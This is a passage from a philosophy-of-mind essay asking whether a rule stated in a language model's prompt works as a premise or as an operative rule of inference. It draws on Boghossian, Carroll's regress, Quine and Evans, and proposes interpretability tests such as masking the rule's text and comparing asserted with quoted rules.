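An ability might seem too little for inference, since many regular transitions between thoughts aren't inferences. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that they are wet. Boghossian's Taking Condition requires "the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion for that reason.

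The condition excludes mere association. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't believe the second on the basis of the first.

However, the condition brings Carroll's regress back in two places. A thinker who takes premises of a certain form to support a certain conclusion has a general thought, and she would seem to need one inference to arrive at it and another to apply it to the case at hand. Boghossian once thought these problems could not be solved. He now answers that thinkers arrive at the basic thoughts by intuition, and that general states can control behaviour directly. For example, a tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand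 if it comes to the right. The intention controls the stroke, and the player doesn't have to infer which one to play.

Marcus argues that the regress doesn't depend on adding premises. If it isn't enough for the premises to move a thinker blindly, then it isn't enough for an appreciation of their support to move her blindly either, and she would need to appreciate that as well. Others give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that processes below conscious reasoning couldn't satisfy it, and concludes that philosophers should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a weaker version. They hold that the core of inference is a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into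 the architecture of the cognitive system, and that this is enough for implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion.

These accounts disagree about whether machines infer at all. Boghossian excludes machines because inference, in his sense, is something we hold the thinker responsible for, and we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. He contrasts his view with Hilary Kornblith's, which counts any transition between representations based on their content as reasoning, such as when a bird learns which animals are harmless and stops pretending to have a broken wing to lure them away. Kornblith would probably count a language model's step from the rule to "Cairo" as reasoning, but Boghossian would not, whatever role the rule played.

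The question about prompts remains even if Boghossian is right, because the tennis example doesn't depend on responsibility. It shows that a state with general content can control behaviour either directly or through a further inference. We can ask which happens in a model without claiming that the model reasons, although Boghossian doesn't extend the example in this way. An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" resembles an intention more than a belief, since it is neither true nor false. Conditionals and definitions, such as "All troff are glon", are closer to Carroll's C.

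### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine's distinction between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it bears directly on implicit weight updates. A rule fits behaviour if it describes it correctly, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Half the boys in a Danish town learn English from one system and half from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each guides the speech of only half of them. Quine adds that a rule guides someone's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it.

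An exact patch fits a model's behaviour in this sense. It correctly describes the output for one prompt and one query, but so do infinitely many other patches, as Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge. The hardware performs none of these patches, so none of them guides the output. A rule stated in the prompt comes closer to meeting Quine's standard for guidance. Changing "capital" to "currency" in the rule changes the answer, so the rule is a cause, and the model can usually repeat it if asked. Applying Quine's standard to models is an inference from his paper. The standard goes against the weight analogy, because the prompted rule counts as a guide partly by remaining a sentence that the model can state.

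However, requiring people to be able to state a rule seems too strict, since native speakers of English can't state most of the grammar they use. Noam Chomsky held that they follow particular rules unconsciously, and Quine asked what evidence could favour one set of unconscious rules over another that allowed the same sentences. According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general consensus is that Chomsky answered this challenge, though King disagrees.

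In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans proposed an answer using a tiny language whose ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives a meaning for each word and a rule for combining them. The theories agree on every sentence, but they suggest different causes inside a speaker. Someone who tacitly knows the word-by-word theory has a single state for each name, which helps to explain how he understands all ten sentences that contain it. He could understand a new combination of familiar words, and an injury might take away all ten sentences at once. In *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987), Martin Davies developed the idea by requiring the causal structure inside the speaker to mirror the structure of the theory, so that a shared axiom corresponds to a shared cause.

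This gives us a way to ask whether a model has a rule or only a list. A model that answers correctly for every country might store each answer separately, or a single state might contribute to all of them. When the rule is in the prompt, the answers trivially share a cause, because the same sentence comes before every query. The informative question is whether the model, after reading that sentence, has a single internal state that contributes to all the answers.

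In the experiment that disabled attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B, one setting stopped the model from following the instruction on plurals but left its use of demonstrations almost intact. By Evans's reasoning, this suggests that the model doesn't rely on the same state for a rule given as an instruction and a rule shown through demonstrations, unless the setting disabled instruction-following in general.

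Evans also distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food has only that one disposition. A man who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or give it to an enemy, depending on what else he wants and believes. We can use this flexibility to identify a premise, which can be combined with other information for many purposes, whereas an operative rule only takes inputs to outputs.

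### The case that a prompted rule becomes operative

The best case for the operative view starts from the limits of Carroll's regress. The regress shows that not every rule can be a premise, but it doesn't show that a rule which begins as a sentence must remain one. Boghossian's example of tacit guidance is using an iPhone. People first learn explicit rules for it and later press the right buttons while thinking about other things. The rules still guide them, and they can recall the rules when something goes wrong.

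A forward pass might do something similar across its layers. Some heads would process the sentence, and later layers would receive a state that makes the model answer with capitals. The experiments with vectors give this some support, since a vector extracted from a prompt can make a model do the task without the text. For stated rules, Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied activations from the end of an instruction, which are fixed before the model processes the query.

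The exact patch seems to complete the argument for the operative view, because it gives the same output as the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of whether the influence of the context has been "fully compiled" into the weights. A compiler translates a program before it runs, while an interpreter goes back to the program's text while running it. On the operative view, the model compiles the rule in this sense.

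### Quoted and denied rules have patches too

An exact patch exists for every prompt, so its existence can't support this case. Dherin and colleagues make this clear, but they don't discuss what it implies for rules that a model reads without following, so the following argument is an inference from their theorem.

We compare four texts that could come before "Egypt:", using an invented vector $d$ for what each text contributes, as listed below. We reuse the matrix $W$ that doubles the second entry of a vector, and the attention output $a = (1, 0)$ for the query alone. The first column of each patch is $Wd$, and the second column is zero.

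| Text before the query | $d$ | First column of the patch | Mismatch after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map a country to its capital city. | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| A sign on the wall read "Map a country to its capital city." | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Do not map a country to its capital city. | (0, −1) | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Map a country to its capital city. Ignore that instruction. | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

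Every patch is exact, including those for the rule on the wall and the rule that the prompt tells the model not to follow. Having an exact patch therefore doesn't make a rule operative, and the theorem can't distinguish a rule that the model follows from one that the prompt only mentions.

Logicians need a similar distinction for premises. Someone who says "If it rained, the streets are wet" uses "it rained" with its usual meaning but doesn't assert that it rained. Engel traces this point to Gottlob Frege and connects it with Carroll's puzzle. A sentence can serve as a premise only if someone asserts or supposes it, and its meaning alone doesn't show whether anyone has.

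A defender of the operative view could reply that the four patches differ, and that only the first makes the model answer with capitals. But for a given $W$ and $a$, the patches differ only in $Wd$, which comes from the attention output, so describing the difference as a weight change adds no information beyond what is in the activations. We would still have to see how the model answers for Egypt, Peru and other countries to find out which rule it follows, because we can't determine this from the theorem.

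### What the trained weights contribute

The patch also depends on the trained weights. Its formula contains $W$ and the text's contribution $d$, which Dherin and colleagues call an analytical device because the model doesn't compute it in any single forward pass. The patch thus measures an effect that the trained weights have already produced from the text. A network with random weights would also have an exact patch for the same sentence, but the patched network wouldn't name capitals. In Ryle's terms, the weights hold the ability and exercise it on the sentence. This too is an inference from the formula, and neither Ryle nor Dherin and colleagues draw it.

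This argument doesn't fully establish that the rule remains a premise, because a rule's origin doesn't determine its role. The networks that turn a document into an adapter also use trained weights to read the text, yet the adapter they produce is a change to the weights that stays the same for every question. Fine-tuning also depends on the existing weights, which determine what each example changes. If needing trained weights to read a text made the result a premise, most of what models learn in fine-tuning would be a premise.

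A better reason for doubt is that the trained weights have to apply the rule again for each query. In an ordinary language model, the activations at the rule's tokens don't change when a new query follows, so the model can compute them once and save them, but attention still has to read them for each query. Linear attention could combine the saved activations into one operator for every query. Softmax attention can't, so the rule looks more like a stored premise that a further step uses.

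After answering "Cairo", a model can still repeat the rule, discuss whether it was sensible, or switch to currencies when given a new instruction. By Evans's standard, this range of uses is a mark of a premise. But the iPhone user can also recite the rules that guide her automatically. The other uses show that the sentence can act as a premise when the model repeats or discusses the rule, though not that it did so when the model answered "Cairo".

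Doubting a rule normally affects whether a person uses it. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, argues that a theory of inference should explain why it is impossible or irrational to draw a conclusion while judging that inference to be bad. If a model called a definition in its prompt wrong but kept applying it, its use of the definition would be independent of its stated judgment. One would have to distinguish this from obedience, since people also follow instructions they think are mistaken.

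### One rule in two roles

A rule may play both roles in the same run, because "premise" and "operative" describe what it does in a particular step. If the prompt says "Map a country to its capital city. Repeat this rule, then answer for Egypt", the model has to copy the rule before it writes "Cairo". The rule is text to copy in the first part of the answer, and a state derived from it may be operative in the second.

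This reply seems right, but it can easily make the distinction empty. Every activation is produced by earlier layers and used by later ones, so we could call any state operative or a premise by choosing the right layer. To avoid this, we can fix the query as the input and the answer as the output. We can then call a prompted rule operative if the model forms one state before it reads the query, and this state leads from query to answer without further use of the rule's text. This proposed definition follows Davies in requiring a shared cause behind many answers, and adds the condition that the cause no longer depends on the rule's text.

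The vectors that Bigoulaeva and colleagues found at the end of an instruction partly meet this definition, although the vector from any single layer had only a weak effect. The vectors that Li, Campbell and colleagues extracted from demonstrations don't meet it, because they formed only at the last token before the answer. Perhaps models treat stated and demonstrated rules differently in this respect, but the two studies used different models and methods.

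Under this definition, a rule stated in the prompt may be neither a premise nor a rule of inference when the task is familiar. If a model learned capitals in training, the operative rule from "Egypt" to "Cairo" is already in its weights, and the sentence in the prompt only selects that rule from many others. Bigoulaeva and colleagues interpret their vectors this way. The distinction between premise and rule of inference therefore applies most clearly to rules that the model can't have learned before it reads the prompt.

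### Testing the role of a prompted rule

#### Removing the text

If a rule becomes operative, its effect should survive when the model can no longer use the text. One could let a model read the rule, then prevent all later tokens from attending to its words while still allowing them to attend to the full stop at the end. The share of the effect that survives would be

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{removed}} - p_{\text{query}}}{p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{query}}}$$

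where the three accuracies are for the model with the text removed, with the query alone and with the text available. If accuracy is 10% for the query alone, 90% with the text and 50% after removal, then $R$ is one half.

The vector experiments come close to this test. Todd and colleagues kept only queries that the model had answered correctly, so we can treat accuracy with the full prompt as 100%. On that basis, $R$ for their function vectors is about 55% in GPT-J and 82% in the largest Llama 2 model. They extracted these vectors from demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues extracted vectors from instructions, and these also recovered only part of the effect.

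All these tasks were familiar, so the vectors may have only selected a rule the model already knew. The made-up dictionaries of Mazzawi and colleagues come closer to testing new content, and with these the fixed patch often failed on questions worded in new ways. But a dictionary is a list of facts, so the test should also use a general rule that the model can't have learned in training.

If the effect survived the removal of the text, that alone would not prove that the rule had become a rule of inference, because the model could still be keeping it as a premise in its activations. The Tortoise could likewise close the notebook, remember everything in it and still refuse to accept Z. If the effect disappeared with the text, that would be good evidence that the model had needed the text when it answered.

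#### Quoting or cancelling the rule

A second test would keep the rule's wording the same and change whether the prompt asserts it. It matters whether the change comes before or after the rule.

| Prompt before "Egypt:" | Activations at the rule's tokens |
|---|---|
| Map a country to its capital city. | baseline |
| The next sentence is only an example of an instruction. Map a country to its capital city. | may differ from the baseline |
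| Map a country to its capital city. The last sentence was only an example of an instruction. | same as the baseline |

In the last prompt, the comment comes too late to affect any activation at the rule's tokens. If it stops the model from naming capitals, we can infer from the architecture that the choice to follow the rule or not is made after the rule's last token. A state formed at that token would not be enough alone to produce the answer. This result wouldn't make the rule a premise, because a prompt can also override rules in the weights, as when Claude followed a new definition of a logical symbol. But it would show when the model determines whether a rule applies.

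One could extract a vector from the second prompt, where the rule is only mentioned, and insert it into a run on the query alone. If this vector worked as well as one from the asserted rule, it would encode what the sentence is about but not that the rule was only an example. We would then have to be careful about calling such vectors rules that the model has adopted.

None of the experiments in earlier sections compares asserted and quoted versions of the same rule. In the closest one, Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 conflicting instructions, which had more effect as inserted vectors than as text in the system prompt. The vectors seem to carry the task without whatever weakened the text's effect, but they may also have overwritten the first task.

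#### Combining the rule with others

A third test is whether a prompted rule can combine with other information, as a premise can. Applying one rule after another isn't enough, because two operative rules could also do this, just as two matrices can act in sequence. For example, a model could map Egypt to Cairo and then write the answer in capital letters. Todd and colleagues tested this kind of forward composition by summing function vectors, which worked for some tasks and failed for others.

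A better test would require the model to reason about the rule itself. Suppose the prompt says "If the item is a blick, answer 'red'." A model with an operative rule would answer "red" when given a blick. Now suppose we ask, "The correct answer was 'green'. Was the item a blick?" A disposition to say "red" in response to "blick" doesn't answer this question, but the stated conditional and the fact that the answer wasn't "red" imply that the item was not a blick.

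Models usually did better at reversals and syllogisms when the facts were in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning on them, as expected if text in the prompt serves as a premise. But better training closed most of the gap, so information in the weights may also be able to serve as a premise.

The two-role reply predicts different results if this test is combined with removing the text. Researchers could extract a vector from the rule about blicks, insert it into a run without the rule, and ask both questions. If the model then output "red" for a blick but could answer the question about "green" only with the text present, the vector would hold an operative rule and the text would still be the premise. If the vector alone were enough for both questions, the model would probably have kept the premise in another form.
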